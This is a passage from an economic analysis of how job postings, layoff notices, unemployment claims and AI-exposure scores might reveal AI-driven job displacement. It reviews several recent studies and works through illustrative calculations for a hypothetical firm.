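A measures how efficiently employers and workers find each other, and the exponent a shows how strongly hires respond to vacancies. *Firm Search in the Labor Market* (Bi, Petrosky-Nadeau and colleagues, 2026), a Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco working paper, used help-wanted advertisements to study 125 years of American hiring. It estimated a matching elasticity of 0.55 for the period since the Second World War. Whether that figure is a or 1 − a, a 20 percent fall in vacancies lowers hires by about 10 to 12 percent if unemployment stays the same. Hires should therefore fall by a smaller percentage than postings.

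Bi and colleagues also found that the relationship between vacancies and unemployment had been stable over the whole period. Ng argues that it has broken down in the past fifteen years because of ghost jobs. Both could be right, since a relationship that holds over a century can still drift for a decade, but forecasts that rely on it could be wrong for that long.

Dividing the two numbers that MyPerfectResume subtracted gives a rough estimate of the lead time. With 7.437 million openings and 5.204 million hires a month, the average opening lasts about 1.4 months, or 43 days, if every hire comes from a recorded opening. Suppose a Larkfield support worker resigns on March 1, 2027, and the firm doesn't advertise the job, which it would once have done by March 5. The missing advertisement would show up in Indeed's data by about March 10. The replacement would have started in mid-April, and JOLTS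 would publish April's hires around the beginning of June. The postings data would therefore show the change about five weeks before the missing hire and twelve weeks before the official figure.

That is the best case, because an analyst would need weeks or months of missing advertisements across many firms to distinguish a real fall from noise. Postings give early notice that headcount won't recover, but not of the first drop, which happens on the day the worker leaves.

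In the 2008 recession, job openings gave a much earlier warning than layoff notices did. JOLTS openings were 19 percent below their March 2007 level by April 2008 and 35 percent below it by September, the month before notices surged. In 2020, openings gave no warning because they fell in March along with everything else.

The long decline after March 2022 is harder to judge. Openings fell by almost half in less than four years, a larger drop than the one before the worst months of 2008, yet unemployment was only 4.4 percent in December 2025. Anyone who took the decline as a sign of another 2008 would have been wrong, but hiring did become slow, and new graduates had a hard time finding a first job.

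## What postings and hiring data have shown about AI

Job openings fell across the whole market after March 2022, so the decline alone can't show whether AI was responsible. Economists have therefore compared employers or occupations that could use AI more with those that could use it less. Their results conflict, partly because much of the data ends before companies made heavy use of AI agents, which carry out multi-step tasks by operating other software.

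### Exposed workplaces in the 2010s

Acemoglu, Autor and colleagues set the pattern for this work before ChatGPT, in *Artificial Intelligence and Jobs* (2022). Using job vacancies from 2010 to 2018 collected by Burning Glass Technologies, now Lightcast, they scored each workplace's exposure to AI by the occupations it advertised for in 2010–12. They then tested whether workplaces with higher scores later hired fewer people for jobs that don't require AI skills. The study left out the information and business services industries, which mostly supply AI to others.

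Their theory doesn't assume that exposure destroys jobs:

change in jobs ≈ exposure × [−1 + (demand elasticity × pass-through − 1) × cost saving]

Exposure is the share of a workplace's tasks that AI can now do, and the −1 is the direct loss of those tasks. The rest is the effect of lower costs. Demand elasticity is the percentage by which sales rise when the price falls by 1 percent, and pass-through is the share of the cost savings that goes into lower prices. Suppose AI can do 20 percent of Larkfield's tasks and cuts their cost by 30 percent, and Larkfield passes on the full saving. Its employment then falls by 14 percent if demand elasticity is 2, but rises by 4 percent if it is 5.

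Workplaces one standard deviation more exposed to AI, roughly the gap between finance and mining, had about 14 percent lower growth in non-AI vacancies from 2010 to 2018. Between workplaces of the same company, the difference was 4.8 percent. Almost all of the difference appeared after 2014, when employers began advertising for many more AI specialists, which makes AI a more believable cause.

The result depends on the exposure score. Acemoglu and his coauthors tried three, and the 14 percent figure comes from the one with the most consistent results. With the second, the effect shrank or changed sign when they compared workplaces within a company. With the third, more exposed workplaces mostly had slightly higher growth.

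Acemoglu and colleagues also found no effect on employment or wages in exposed occupations, and none on employment in exposed industries. This is compatible with their finding that some workplaces hired less than others, because the people those workplaces didn't hire may have found work elsewhere. They also attribute only a small part of AI adoption to the kind of exposure they measured. By their rough calculation, it lowered non-AI hiring by about 1 percent in finance. An analyst watching occupational totals in 2018 would have had no warning, even with eight years of data.

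### Agents and share prices

The newest study, *The Rise of Agents and the Labor Market* (Borri, Cheremukhin and colleagues, 2026), measures exposure using records of AI use instead of a list of tasks. The records come from OpenRouter, a service that passes users' requests to more than 400 AI models. OpenRouter handles about 2 percent of the world's AI use, measured in tokens, the short pieces of text that models read and write. Borri and colleagues count a token as agentic if it belongs to a response that ends with the model calling another program, for example to run code or search a database.

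| Month | Total tokens (trillions) | Agentic share |
|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | 2.2 | 0.3% |
| September 2025 | 21.4 | 8.5% |
| December 2025 | 26.0 | 21.5% |
| March 2026 | 76.9 | 50.6% |
| June 2026 | 188.3 | 63.8% |
| September 2026 (27 days) | 483.3 | 76.8% |

Agentic use on OpenRouter grew about 200-fold in the year to September 2026, though some of the growth may come from new customers joining the platform. The number of tasks people gave to agents probably grew less, because agents use far more text. In a sample from the summer and autumn of 2026, the average agent request used about 48,000 tokens and the average coding request 61,000, compared with 9,500 for other requests.

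To find out which companies this growth affects, Borri and his coauthors looked at share prices. For each listed company they estimated:

weekly return = constant + β × (growth in agentic tokens) + m × (market return) + error

The return and the market return are both net of the interest rate on safe assets. β, which they call the agentic beta, is high if, in weeks when agent use grows quickly, a company's shares tend to do better than expected from the market return alone. They re-estimated it every month using data from the previous 26 weeks.

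They then counted job postings in Lightcast's data, which contained nearly 194 million American postings from January 2022 to July 2026. About 18 percent of these, or 34.8 million, came from the 1,784 listed companies in the study. Growth in postings over the next six months was 2.11 percent lower at companies whose agentic beta was one standard deviation higher, after controlling for industry, size, profitability and other characteristics. Over nine months it was 3.20 percent lower. The average company placed about 2,000 postings in six months, so 2.11 percent is about 42 postings. A similar beta for AI use in general did not predict growth in postings once they included the agentic beta.

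A second test used the September 29, 2025 release of Claude Code 2.0, a new version of Anthropic's coding agent that could work for longer on its own. Borri and his coauthors fixed each company's beta three days before the release and followed its postings afterward. Companies with a beta one standard deviation higher had 4.73 percent lower growth in postings over six months and 4.33 percent lower over nine. When the researchers compared advertisements for the same occupation at different companies, the six-month difference was 3.28 percent. Beta had no statistically significant relationship with postings in any month from January 2024 until the release.

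The decline did not extend to senior jobs. With general AI exposure held constant, a one-standard-deviation higher beta was associated with 4.54 percent lower growth in non-senior postings. For senior postings, growth was 0.39 percent lower, a difference indistinguishable from zero. Jobs asking for at least six years of experience also showed no decline, nor did the few postings that mentioned using AI tools. The finding is not specific to first jobs, since junior titles made up only about 10 percent of postings and senior titles 11 percent, leaving most "non-senior" postings in between. The decline in junior postings was also not significantly different from the decline in the rest.

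### What a share price can identify

Share prices are useful as a measure of exposure to AI because investors may know that a company is about to automate its billing department before any survey or job advertisement shows it. Borri and colleagues also tried three of the occupational scores that most researchers use, and none significantly predicted which companies would cut back on postings after the release once they controlled for industry and company characteristics.

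A company's shares might rise with agent use because it supplies data centers, or because something else affects both its share price and agent use, so a high beta doesn't show that the company itself uses agents. As a check, Borri and his coauthors searched company filings. Companies with a beta one standard deviation higher were 1.4 percentage points more likely to mention AI agents in the next six months, compared with an average of 5.5 percent. The beta therefore provides some information about agents, but most high-beta companies did not mention them.

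The pattern of losses is also odd for a coding agent. After the release, a higher beta was associated with 2.8 percent lower growth in postings for production and transportation jobs, compared with 2.3 percent for management, business, science and arts jobs. The effect was largest among healthcare companies, and it was small and statistically insignificant among technology and telecom companies, where we would expect a coding agent to matter most.

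The betas for the event study could also partly reflect how well companies recovered from the tariff shock. They come from share prices in the 26 weeks before late September 2025, a period that began just before the tariff announcements of that April. If tariffs were the explanation, we would expect postings to have diverged before October, but the researchers found no significant sign of that. They could have missed a small divergence, because their estimate for October has a margin of error of about 4 percentage points either way, and the estimates for earlier months are probably about as imprecise.

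The gap in postings did not widen as agent use grew. It was 7.6 percent in January 2026 and 5.4 percent in June, although agentic tokens increased 13-fold between those months. The drop could be noise, and companies may have cut hiring early because they expected agents to improve. Still, if agents were steadily taking over work at these companies, the gap should have widened.

For early warning, the finding is more useful for groups of companies than for individual ones. Without other controls, the beta explains only about 1 percent of the variation in posting growth after the release. The method also can't cover privately owned companies such as Larkfield. Like the results for the 2010s, these results compare companies, so they don't show how many jobs the economy lost.

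### Fewer advertisements or different ones

An employer can also keep advertising a job but change what it involves. Wang and colleagues separated the two responses using about 9.4 million postings, sampled from the Lightcast data for January 2021 through June 2025. A language model listed the tasks in each advertisement and judged whether generative AI could substantially speed them up. The researchers then grouped the postings by occupation, industry and seniority, and split the change in average exposure into three parts:

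change = Σ(change in share × old exposure) + Σ(old share × change in exposure) + Σ(change in share × change in exposure)

Suppose half of an insurer's advertisements are for support workers, with an exposure of 0.6, and half are for building inspectors, with an exposure of 0.2. The average exposure is 0.40. A year later, 40 percent are for support workers and 60 percent are for inspectors, and the insurer has rewritten the support job so that its exposure is 0.5. The average falls by 0.08 to 0.32. The shift toward inspectors accounts for −0.04 of the change, the rewriting for −0.05, and the combination of the two for +0.01.

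The average AI exposure of job postings fell through 2023 and then partly recovered. From the third quarter of 2023 onward, shifts between kinds of job accounted for 52 percent of the decline, and redesign within each kind accounted for 39.5 percent. Among senior postings, shifts between kinds of job accounted for about 71 percent.

Counts of postings by occupation miss the redesign, because they don't change when an employer rewrites a job. The redesign isn't displacement by itself, since the employer is still hiring. Some of it may be a change in wording rather than in the work, because the model could find fewer exposed tasks if employers use AI to write vaguer advertisements. The study also has no comparison group of employers that didn't use AI, so it can't separate the effect of AI from that of the end of the technology hiring boom, which would also have reduced the share of highly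 exposed jobs.

### Junior hiring at companies that adopt AI

Hosseini and Lichtinger (2025), in *Generative AI as Seniority-Biased Technological Change*, looked at who was working at each company. In a version updated in May 2026, they used LinkedIn résumés, compiled by Revelio Labs, of about 65 million workers at more than 280,000 companies. They counted a company as an adopter if it had advertised for someone to build generative AI into its operations. By March 2025, 10,433 companies had done so. These adopters made up only 3.7 percent of the companies in the sample but employed about 16 percent of the workers.

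From 2015, junior employment followed the same path at AI adopters and other companies. The two groups began to diverge in early 2023, and after six quarters junior employment was about 9 percent lower at adopters. Senior employment did not diverge in this way. The gap may have opened too early for AI to explain it. Few companies could have automated much within months of ChatGPT's release, and many of those counted as adopters in the study had not yet advertised for an AI specialist.

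A second test dealt with this by lining up companies by the date they first placed such an advertisement. Junior employment began to fall about two quarters later and was down 8 percent after eight quarters, with no significant difference beforehand. The pattern is consistent with AI as the cause, though a company that starts an AI project may be reorganizing in other ways too. Hosseini and Lichtinger suggest that the early decline came from companies leaving jobs empty because they expected AI to do them soon. If those expectations were too optimistic, the companies may start hiring juniors again.

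The decline came mainly from slower hiring. The rate at which junior workers resigned or lost their jobs at companies that adopted AI fell relative to other companies. An analyst watching only departures would have concluded that junior jobs at these companies were becoming more secure.

### Where researchers find no fall

In *AI Adoption and Firms' Job-Posting Behavior* (2026), Federal Reserve economists Liu and Webber find no decline in total job postings linked to AI use. They compared 72 industries using a Census Bureau survey of businesses' AI use. Industries that used AI more did not later advertise fewer jobs. They then measured adoption at about a million companies by the share of each company's job advertisements that asked for AI skills. Higher shares were associated with very slightly more postings in the following months and no difference after a year.

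These tests can rule out a large effect but not one as small as Borri and his coauthors found. In the industry comparison with a six-month lag, 10 percentage points more adoption goes with 0.3 percent fewer postings, but the margin of error runs from a fall of about 4 percent to a rise of 3 percent. The company comparison is far more precise, but it could mislead because fast-growing companies may hire AI specialists and everyone else at the same time. Acemoglu and his coauthors found this pattern in the 2010s, when AI adoption by itself went with more hiring. The negative effect appeared only when they measured exposure by the tasks a workplace already did.

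The data also end in November 2025, two months after the release of Claude Code 2.0, when agents accounted for only 12 percent of OpenRouter's tokens. Liu and Webber point out that total postings could stay steady while postings fell in some occupations, if companies advertised more jobs in others.

The New York Fed's *Do Job Postings Show Early Labor‑Market Effects of AI?* (Liberty Street Economics, 2026) compares occupations by their exposure to AI, using a score from Anthropic that gives more weight to tasks people already hand over to AI. Postings fell further in exposed occupations, but the gap began to open before ChatGPT's release and stopped widening after 2023. Within exposed occupations, junior and senior postings moved roughly in parallel through 2025.

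This can be true even though junior employment fell 9 percent at adopters. If adopters have about 16 percent of junior jobs, the same as their share of all jobs in the sample, a 9 percent fall there lowers the total by only 1.4 percent. Ordinary variation in a national postings series could easily hide a drop that small, especially if other companies hired some of the people that adopters didn't.

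Software development is the hardest case to reconcile with the expectation that occupations exposed to AI will shrink. *What is really happening to jobs?*, a review from the Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research, cites a July 2026 Indeed Hiring Lab analysis which found that postings for developers had grown faster over the previous year than those for other occupations. A year's growth doesn't show whether developer postings have recovered from their decline after 2022. But a warning system that treated falling developer postings as the first sign of displacement would have shown an improvement by mid-2026, just as AI agents came to account for most of OpenRouter's traffic.

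The results are mixed, but some companies that are exposed to AI or adopting it have probably hired fewer people below senior level than they otherwise would have. So far, the effect has been too small, or too well offset by hiring elsewhere, to show up clearly in the totals for industries and occupations.

### Hiring less or dismissing more

The evidence is more consistent about how displacement happens, which appears to be more through reduced hiring than through layoffs. In both a Stanford study of payroll records and Hosseini and Lichtinger's study of résumés, the decline in employment among young workers came mainly from reduced hiring. SIEPR reports that human resources executives also see AI's effects more in combined roles and avoided hires than in layoffs.

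The Burning Glass Institute, a research organization, and RAISE US produced the largest estimate, which Axios' *1m+ missing jobs* (2026) reported in November. They estimated that the United States had 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than its pre-pandemic trend would predict. White-collar employment had fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy added 4.4 million jobs. They attribute the gap to people who were never hired, not to layoffs, and name AI as a possible cause.

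The estimate of 1.5 million missing jobs is more than ten times the job cuts that companies attributed to AI in the first eleven months of 2026, but it isn't a count of jobs lost to AI. It depends on how fast white-collar employment would have grown if the old trend had continued. In a white-collar workforce of 50 million, for example, raising the assumed growth rate by 0.2 percentage points a year would add about 700,000 missing jobs after seven years. The estimate also includes any jobs lost to other causes of slow hiring, such as high interest rates.

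*Generative AI: the first changes in the labour market are affecting young people* (Banque de France, 2026) reported a similar pattern in France, where permanent hiring of young people had fallen more in AI-exposed occupations since late 2022, with no discernible fall in total headcount. In Canada, however, Statistics Canada found no broad evidence that AI had substantially cut hiring, and youth hiring also fell in jobs with little exposure to AI, according to Head Topics' *StatCan study finds little evidence AI is driving youth hiring decline* (2026). The fall in those jobs suggests that something other than AI explains at least part of the decline in youth hiring.

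Clients can cut freelance work by no longer placing orders, much as employers can cut jobs by not hiring. The review *AI and jobs* (del Rio-Chanona, Ernst and colleagues, 2025) reports that demand in online labor markets fell by 20 to 50 percent for skills that AI can easily replace, such as writing and translation.

Employers can reduce staff without layoffs partly because of ordinary turnover. To match JOLTS, Acemoglu and his coauthors assume that 40 percent of workers leave their employer each year, the same rate at which Larkfield's remaining support workers resigned. The JOLTS figure includes dismissals, so the rate of voluntary departures is lower, but many employers could still shrink a department considerably in a year or two by not replacing people who leave. They would also avoid severance pay and bad publicity.

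### When layoffs would take over

This could change if AI becomes much cheaper than the people it replaces. Fofanah (2026), in *Displacement Is Endogenous*, built a computer simulation of 300 people and 25 firms in which AI systems apply for jobs alongside humans. A firm dismisses someone if a capable AI system is available and:

(worker's wage − AI's cost) × 12 periods > cost of dismissal

Suppose a support worker at Larkfield costs $4,000 a month and dismissing one costs $8,000. If an AI replacement costs 70 percent as much as the worker, Larkfield saves $14,400 over 12 months, which is more than the dismissal cost, so it dismisses the worker. If the AI costs 90 percent as much, Larkfield saves only $4,800, so it waits for someone to resign.

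Fofanah ran the simulation 30 times at each price and compared the results with runs without AI:

| AI's cost relative to the human wage | Dismissals per run | Fewer people employed | Rise in unemployment rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 22 | 12.2 | 4.1 points |
| 80% | 22 | 20.9 | 7.0 points |
| 90% | 0 | 22.4 | 7.5 points |
| 100% | 0 | 27.7 | 9.2 points |

To separate the effects of hiring and dismissal at the 70 percent price, Fofanah made dismissal so expensive that it never happened. AI still reduced employment by 5.0 people, all through hiring, so dismissals accounted for the other 7.2. Most of the dismissed workers found new jobs, but they had to compete for them with AI applicants and people already unemployed. When AI cost as much as a person, nobody was dismissed, so the entire loss came through hiring.

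Total employment fell less when AI was cheap because firms expanded and hired people for some of the new positions. Acemoglu and his coauthors included this effect of lower costs in their theory, and here too it depends on demand. When Fofanah made customers less responsive to price, AI priced at 70 percent of the wage eliminated 21.6 jobs, 13.0 of them through reduced hiring. Layoffs therefore accounted for more of the job loss than reduced hiring only when AI was cheap and demand was fairly responsive to price.

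The simulation's numbers don't apply to any real economy, because wages never change in it and there are always more AI applicants. Fofanah also didn't test AI that costs less than 70 percent of the wage, although software that handles thousands of customer questions could cost far less per job. Under the simulation's rule, even a dismissal cost of eight periods' wages, which prevented every layoff, would stop protecting workers once AI cost less than a third of the wage.

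The dismissal rule gives forecasters a reason to expect layoff notices to come late. Employers can reduce hiring and wait if AI costs nearly as much as people or they are unsure that it works. Notices would increase only once the savings were large and certain enough to justify dismissing people. A low count of notices is therefore weak evidence that AI isn't displacing anyone, and a sudden rise might mean that displacement already under way had sped up.

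If Larkfield had shrunk its 150-person support desk only by not replacing people who left, the desk would have had 90 people after one year, 54 after two and 36 before the end of the third. Larkfield would have cut the same 114 jobs without filing a layoff notice. Its job postings would have fallen immediately, with about 60 fewer advertisements in the first year, or about five fewer a month.

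## Sorting notices, postings and claims by occupation

A drop of five job advertisements a month at Larkfield suggests displacement by AI only if an analyst knows that the lost advertisements were for support workers. AI would be an unlikely cause if they were for cleaners.

Occupation is the usual link between a job loss and AI because technology takes over tasks, and people in the same occupation do similar tasks wherever they work. Frank and colleagues give the example of secretaries, who work in many industries. If AI took over much of their work, the figures for any single industry might not change much, but the figures for secretaries would.

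An analyst can link these records to AI exposure by giving each job a standard occupation code and then looking up an AI exposure score for that code. Both steps involve judgment, and most public records of job loss don't contain enough detail to assign the code.

### From a job to an exposure score

Federal agencies sort jobs using the Standard Occupational Classification. Each detailed occupation has a six-digit code, and the first two digits give its major group. Customer service representatives, for example, are 43-4051, and 43 is office and administrative support. The Department of Labor sponsors O\*NET, a database that lists the tasks people do in each occupation. *Who Counts as Exposed?* (Mouchel, Bouquet and Sheffi, 2026) uses a version that covers 923 occupations with about 20 tasks each.

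The most widely used exposure score comes from *GPTs are GPTs* (Eloundou, Manning and colleagues, 2023). Human raters and GPT-4 judged whether a large language model could at least halve the time a task takes without lowering quality. They rated a task E1 if the model could do this alone, E2 if it would need extra software built around it, and E0 if neither would be enough. The main score counts E1 tasks as 1, E2 tasks as 0.5 and E0 tasks as 0. O\*NET's core tasks get twice the weight of supplemental ones.

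Here are invented ratings for a support worker at Larkfield. The last two columns are for a different score, explained below.

| Task | Type | Rating | Score | Share of time | Use of Claude |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer routine questions | Core | E1 | 1 | 40% | Automated |
| Look up the status of claims | Core | E2 | 0.5 | 20% | Too little to count |
| Record each call | Core | E2 | 0.5 | 15% | Too little to count |
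| Calm angry callers | Core | E0 | 0 | 15% | Too little to count |
| Write follow-up letters | Supplemental | E1 | 1 | 10% | Assisted |

exposure = (2 × 1 + 2 × 0.5 + 2 × 0.5 + 2 × 0 + 1 × 1) ÷ 9 = 0.56

In Frank and colleagues' table, customer service representatives score 0.567, a simple average of 15 tasks. Software developers score 0.868 and dishwashers 0.

Eloundou and colleagues don't distinguish between tasks where AI would help a worker and tasks where it would replace one, so a score of 0.56 doesn't mean that AI will eliminate 56 percent of support jobs. They acknowledge that their raters knew a lot about language models but came from a narrow range of occupations. The human raters and GPT-4 gave the same label only about 66 percent of the time.

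The half weight for E2 tasks is also a choice, and it has a large effect. In the example, the score would be 0.33 if E2 tasks counted for nothing and 0.78 if they counted in full. According to the human ratings, 2.3 percent of occupations have at least half their tasks exposed if E2 tasks count for nothing, 21.6 percent if they count for half and 47.3 percent if they count in full. Mouchel and his coauthors argue that no data can settle which weight is right, because the answer depends on how much credit to give AI for software that nobody has built yet.

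### What AI could do and what people use it for

In March 2026 Anthropic, the company that makes the AI model Claude, published a score based partly on how people use its products. A task counts only if Eloundou and colleagues rated it E1 or E2 and it appears often enough in work-related use of Claude. Mouchel and colleagues give the threshold as 100 observations. A task gets full weight if people hand it over to Claude entirely and half weight if they work on it together. Anthropic then averages the tasks by the share of working time each takes up. For the support worker in the table:

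observed exposure = 0.40 × 1 + 0.10 × 0.5 = 0.45

Computer programmers have the highest observed exposure, at 75 percent, followed by customer service representatives. Data entry keyers are also near the top, at 67 percent. About 30 percent of workers are in occupations that score zero, including cooks and bartenders.

Observed exposure is usually far below what AI could do in theory. For computer and mathematical occupations, Anthropic puts theoretical exposure at 94 percent and observed exposure at 33 percent. But Frank and colleagues calculate a theoretical exposure of only 74 percent for the same group from the same task ratings. They weight every occupation equally, while Anthropic gives more weight to time-consuming tasks and larger occupations. This difference in weighting probably doesn't explain the whole 20-point gap, so Anthropic may also be counting E2 tasks in full.

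One advantage of observed use as an early warning is that it can change as employers adopt AI, while the 2023 ratings stay the same until someone repeats them. But a low score may only mean that workers use a different product. Lawyers, for example, may prefer specialized legal software. Observed exposure also depends partly on the 2023 ratings, since a task that Eloundou and colleagues rated E0 gets zero however often people use Claude for it.

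Even for broad occupational groups, the ranking by AI exposure depends on which AI product is measured. *Who Uses AI?* (2026) ranked the 22 major groups by eleven measures of exposure. Rankings based on different periods of Claude use had correlations above 0.85 with one another, but only 0.43 to 0.79 with rankings based on Microsoft Copilot, ChatGPT and a population survey.

Scores built by different methods can disagree much more. Frank, Ahn and Moro (2025), in *AI exposure predicts unemployment risk*, compared scores published over more than a decade and found that one typically explained only about 7 percent of the variation in another. Some of this disagreement is expected, because the scores covered robots and ordinary software as well as AI. Two AI scores can agree closely. *Dull, Dirty, Dangerous?* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.83 between a language-model score and an older AI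 score, so each explains about 69 percent of the variation in the other. But *Global Automation Atlas* (2026), which also covers physical work, reports a correlation of only 0.41 between its index and one of Eloundou and colleagues' scores.

An analyst who uses only one score can't tell whether a warning reflects what is happening to jobs or how someone rated the tasks in those jobs. A pattern that appears with several scores is more convincing, provided the scores don't all rely on the same ratings.

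### Job titles in layoff notices

Most layoff notices can't be sorted by occupation, but some employers attach a list of job titles. In May 2025 Microsoft notified Washington State that it would lay off 1,985 workers. Bloomberg reviewed the state's documents and found that more than 40 percent of the jobs being cut were in software engineering. Product managers and program managers also lost their jobs.

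Coding these titles by hand shows where the difficulties are. The exposure scores below come from Frank and colleagues' table.

| Job title | Possible occupation | Major group | Exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software engineer | Software developers (15-1252) | Computer and mathematical | 0.868 |
| Technical program manager | Information technology project managers (15-1299) | Computer and mathematical | 0.571 |
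| Technical program manager | Project management specialists (13-1082) | Business and financial | 0.550 |
| Product manager | Marketing managers (11-2021) | Management | 0.500 |
| Product manager | Computer and information systems managers (11-3021) | Management | 0.529 |

Software engineers are easy to assign to an occupation, but product managers have no obvious code. A technical program manager fits two occupations in different major groups, so the choice between them determines whether a lost job is counted in computing or in business and finance. The choice of code changes the score little for these titles, but a vaguer title such as "analyst" could mean a data scientist, with a score of 0.750, or a management analyst, with a score of 0.409.

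A list of titles also needs a comparison. Software engineers make up a large share of Microsoft's staff, so they would account for many of the layoffs even if the company had cut every department equally. To find out whether it singled them out, an analyst would calculate:

relative cut = occupation's share of layoffs ÷ occupation's share of staff

At Larkfield, support workers made up 100 percent of the layoffs and 62.5 percent of the staff, which gives a relative cut of 1.6. A value above 1 shows that a company concentrated its cuts in an occupation, but not that AI was the reason. The notice gives only the occupation's share of the layoffs, so the analyst would have to get its share of the staff from another source, such as online résumés.

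Job titles in layoff notices can show which jobs are at risk about two months before the layoffs. But employers and states don't provide titles consistently, which makes them a poor basis for a national series. An apparent rise in programmer layoffs could mean only that more employers had started listing titles. California's SB 951 will require employers to report occupations, which should eventually help.

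Job postings are easier to sort because they nearly always include a title and usually describe the work. Researchers can also search the text for particular tasks and skills. *Extracting O\*NET Features from the NLx Corpus* (2025) describes one such project, which builds public data from a large collection of postings.

### What claims, surveys and payrolls can add

The ETA 203, the states' monthly report on people drawing unemployment benefits, is the only one of the official records that covers occupation, state and month together. It counts people with continuing claims in the week that includes the 12th of the month and sorts them by their most recent occupation. Because it isn't a sample, even its small counts have no sampling error.

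The report's main weakness is that it uses only the 22 major groups. The group for arts, design, entertainment, sports and media has an average exposure score of 0.471, but it includes both athletes, who score 0, and interpreters and translators, who score 0.882. If translators lost work to AI while athletes and dancers were unaffected, the report would show only a small rise in claims for the whole group.

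Some states also fail to match their occupation records to the federal codes. Frank and colleagues examined the reports from January 2020 through October 2025 and found 2,901 cases in which a state listed no claimants for a major group in a given month. These cases make up less than 5 percent of the total, but Delaware and California account for 77 percent of them. California reports claimants from computing but almost none from management or from business and finance, which can't be true of a state that size. Analysts therefore can't use this report to look for displacement among California's accountants or managers.

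The federal government's annual employment survey is too slow to fill the gap, and its monthly household survey, which asks unemployed people about their last job, has far too small a sample to give estimates by occupation within each state. Even nationally, the household survey can detect only large changes. Anthropic used it to compare changes in unemployment rates between the quarter of workers most exposed to AI and workers with no exposure, and estimated that the comparison could detect a difference of about 1 percentage point. A quarter of American workers is about 40 million people, so AI could put several hundred thousand of them out of work without producing a clear result in the survey.

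Private payroll records are detailed and quickly available. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *AI Economic Indicators* (2026) uses data from ADP, which handles pay for about one in six American workers. It tracks more than 730 occupations at 25,000 firms, which had 4.6 million workers with an occupation code in November 2022, and updates its figures every month.

But these workers are not typical of the country, or even of ADP's clients. The researchers include only firms that stayed in the data for a full five years, so that a firm changing its payroll company doesn't look like a mass layoff. This also excludes firms that closed or started up during the period, so the sample misses any jobs lost because AI drove an employer out of business, as well as jobs at new companies. The sample also has relatively few workers in occupations with little exposure to AI. The least exposed fifth of occupations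 accounts for 6.4 percent of its workers, and the most exposed fifth for 38.3 percent.

### Measuring unemployment risk

A rise in claims from office workers could mean that more of them are losing their jobs or only that the state has more office workers. Unemployment risk corrects for this by relating the number of claimants to the size of the occupation. The published formula counts the claimants themselves as part of the occupation:

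unemployment risk = claimants ÷ (claimants + employed)

Suppose that in Larkfield's state, office and administrative support has 3,000 claimants and 97,000 employed workers. The risk is 3,000 ÷ 100,000, or 3 percent. If all 90 of Larkfield's dismissed workers claimed benefits, the risk would rise to 3.09 percent, a change too small for anyone to notice in one month.

The broad groups can hide much larger losses in single occupations. Suppose 450 of the 3,000 claimants had worked in customer support. If AI then doubled that number to 900 across the state, the risk for the whole group would rise only from 3 to 3.4 percent. An analyst looking at the group would see a 14 percent increase in risk, even though the risk for support workers had risen by about 100 percent.

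The employment figure comes from the annual survey, so it doesn't change from month to month. If employers in the state stopped replacing support workers who resigned, unemployment risk would stay almost the same at first, because few of those who resigned could claim benefits and the fall in employment wouldn't appear until the next annual figures. When it did, the risk would rise slightly even if nobody had been dismissed, because the same number of claimants would be divided by a smaller employment figure.

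In their 2026 study, which found that risk in exposed occupations started rising before ChatGPT's release, Frank and colleagues multiply the number of claimants by four to turn a weekly count into a monthly one:

unemployment risk = (4 × claimants) ÷ (4 × claimants + employed)

In the example, this raises the risk from 3 percent to 11 percent. The adjustment probably overstates the monthly risk, because it counts many people more than once when they claim benefits for several weeks in a row. The adjustment makes little difference to trends. Larkfield's layoffs would raise the risk by just under 3 percent of its previous level with either formula. But a forecaster who compares a level from one formula with a level from the other could mistake the change of formula for a surge in unemployment.

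### How well exposure scores explained past unemployment

Frank, Ahn and Moro's 2025 study tested whether exposure scores predicted past job loss. It used unemployment risk for each major occupational group, state and month from 2010 to 2020, about 140,000 observations.

Unemployment risk contained information that the usual figures lack. An occupation's share of employment had a correlation of only −0.13 with its unemployment risk. Among computer and mathematical workers in Nebraska, the two rose together, with a correlation of 0.86. An occupation can therefore grow while more of its workers claim benefits, perhaps because employers are hiring people with different skills from those they let go.

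The researchers then tested how much of the variation in risk the exposure scores could explain. The best single score, by Melanie Arntz and her coauthors, used the skills each occupation requires to estimate how easily it could be automated. A better-known estimate by Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne explained almost none of the variation.

| What the model included | Variation explained |
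|---|---|
| Frey and Osborne's score alone | 0.1% |
| Arntz and her coauthors' score alone | 10.7% |
| All the exposure scores | 29.8% |
| Skills, education, state, year and month, but no exposure scores | 57.4% |
| All of the above | 75.5% |

Adding the scores to the other information increased the explained variation by 18.1 percentage points. Frank, Ahn and Moro interpret this as evidence that technology contributes to unemployment and conclude that analysts should combine several scores instead of relying on one.

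Combining scores is sensible, but the improvement is weaker evidence about technology than it appears. There are only 22 major groups, and each score gives every group a fixed number. With 21 sufficiently different scores, a model could reproduce every average difference between the groups, whatever the scores measured. This model used 12 exposure scores and the share of workers with a degree. An earlier version of the paper, Frank, Ahn and Moro (2023), also used ten measures of skills. Some of the improvement could therefore come from differences between occupations that long predate modern AI, such as construction workers claiming benefits more often than managers.

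The direction of the effects is also a problem. In the 2023 version, adding only Frey and Osborne's score to the other information raised the share of variation explained from 57.9 to 69.0 percent. But the score had a negative weight, so occupations that seemed easier to automate had lower unemployment risk once the model accounted for skills and education. In the published version, the score for language models also has a small negative weight. That can't be an effect of chatbots, because the data end before ChatGPT was released.

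Explaining past differences is also easier than forecasting. The researchers repeatedly set aside a tenth of the observations to test the model on, and the scores still improved its predictions. But if they chose those observations at random, as is usual, the model could have predicted April's figures for Ohio's office workers using March's and May's, and a forecaster in April wouldn't have May's. A pseudo real-time test would instead fit the model to data through 2018, for example, and use it to predict 2019.

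Such a test might go badly because the relationships changed over time. A score for computer use became a better predictor of high unemployment risk until 2016, then weakened, and by 2020 was associated with lower risk. The researchers suggest that working from home during the pandemic may explain the reversal. A forecast for 2020 that used the 2016 weights would have assigned the highest risk to some of the jobs that turned out to be safest.

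The study gives forecasters a reason to collect unemployment data by occupation and to try more than one exposure score. But a high score alone is a poor predictor of who will lose their job, and the scores can't show when job losses will happen because they don't change from month to month.

### Adding occupation to wage records

Better data could come from the wage records that most employers already file with their state every quarter. These records list each worker's pay, and states use them to run unemployment insurance. They cover nearly all employees, including those at small firms and at firms that later close, but in most states they don't include the worker's occupation.

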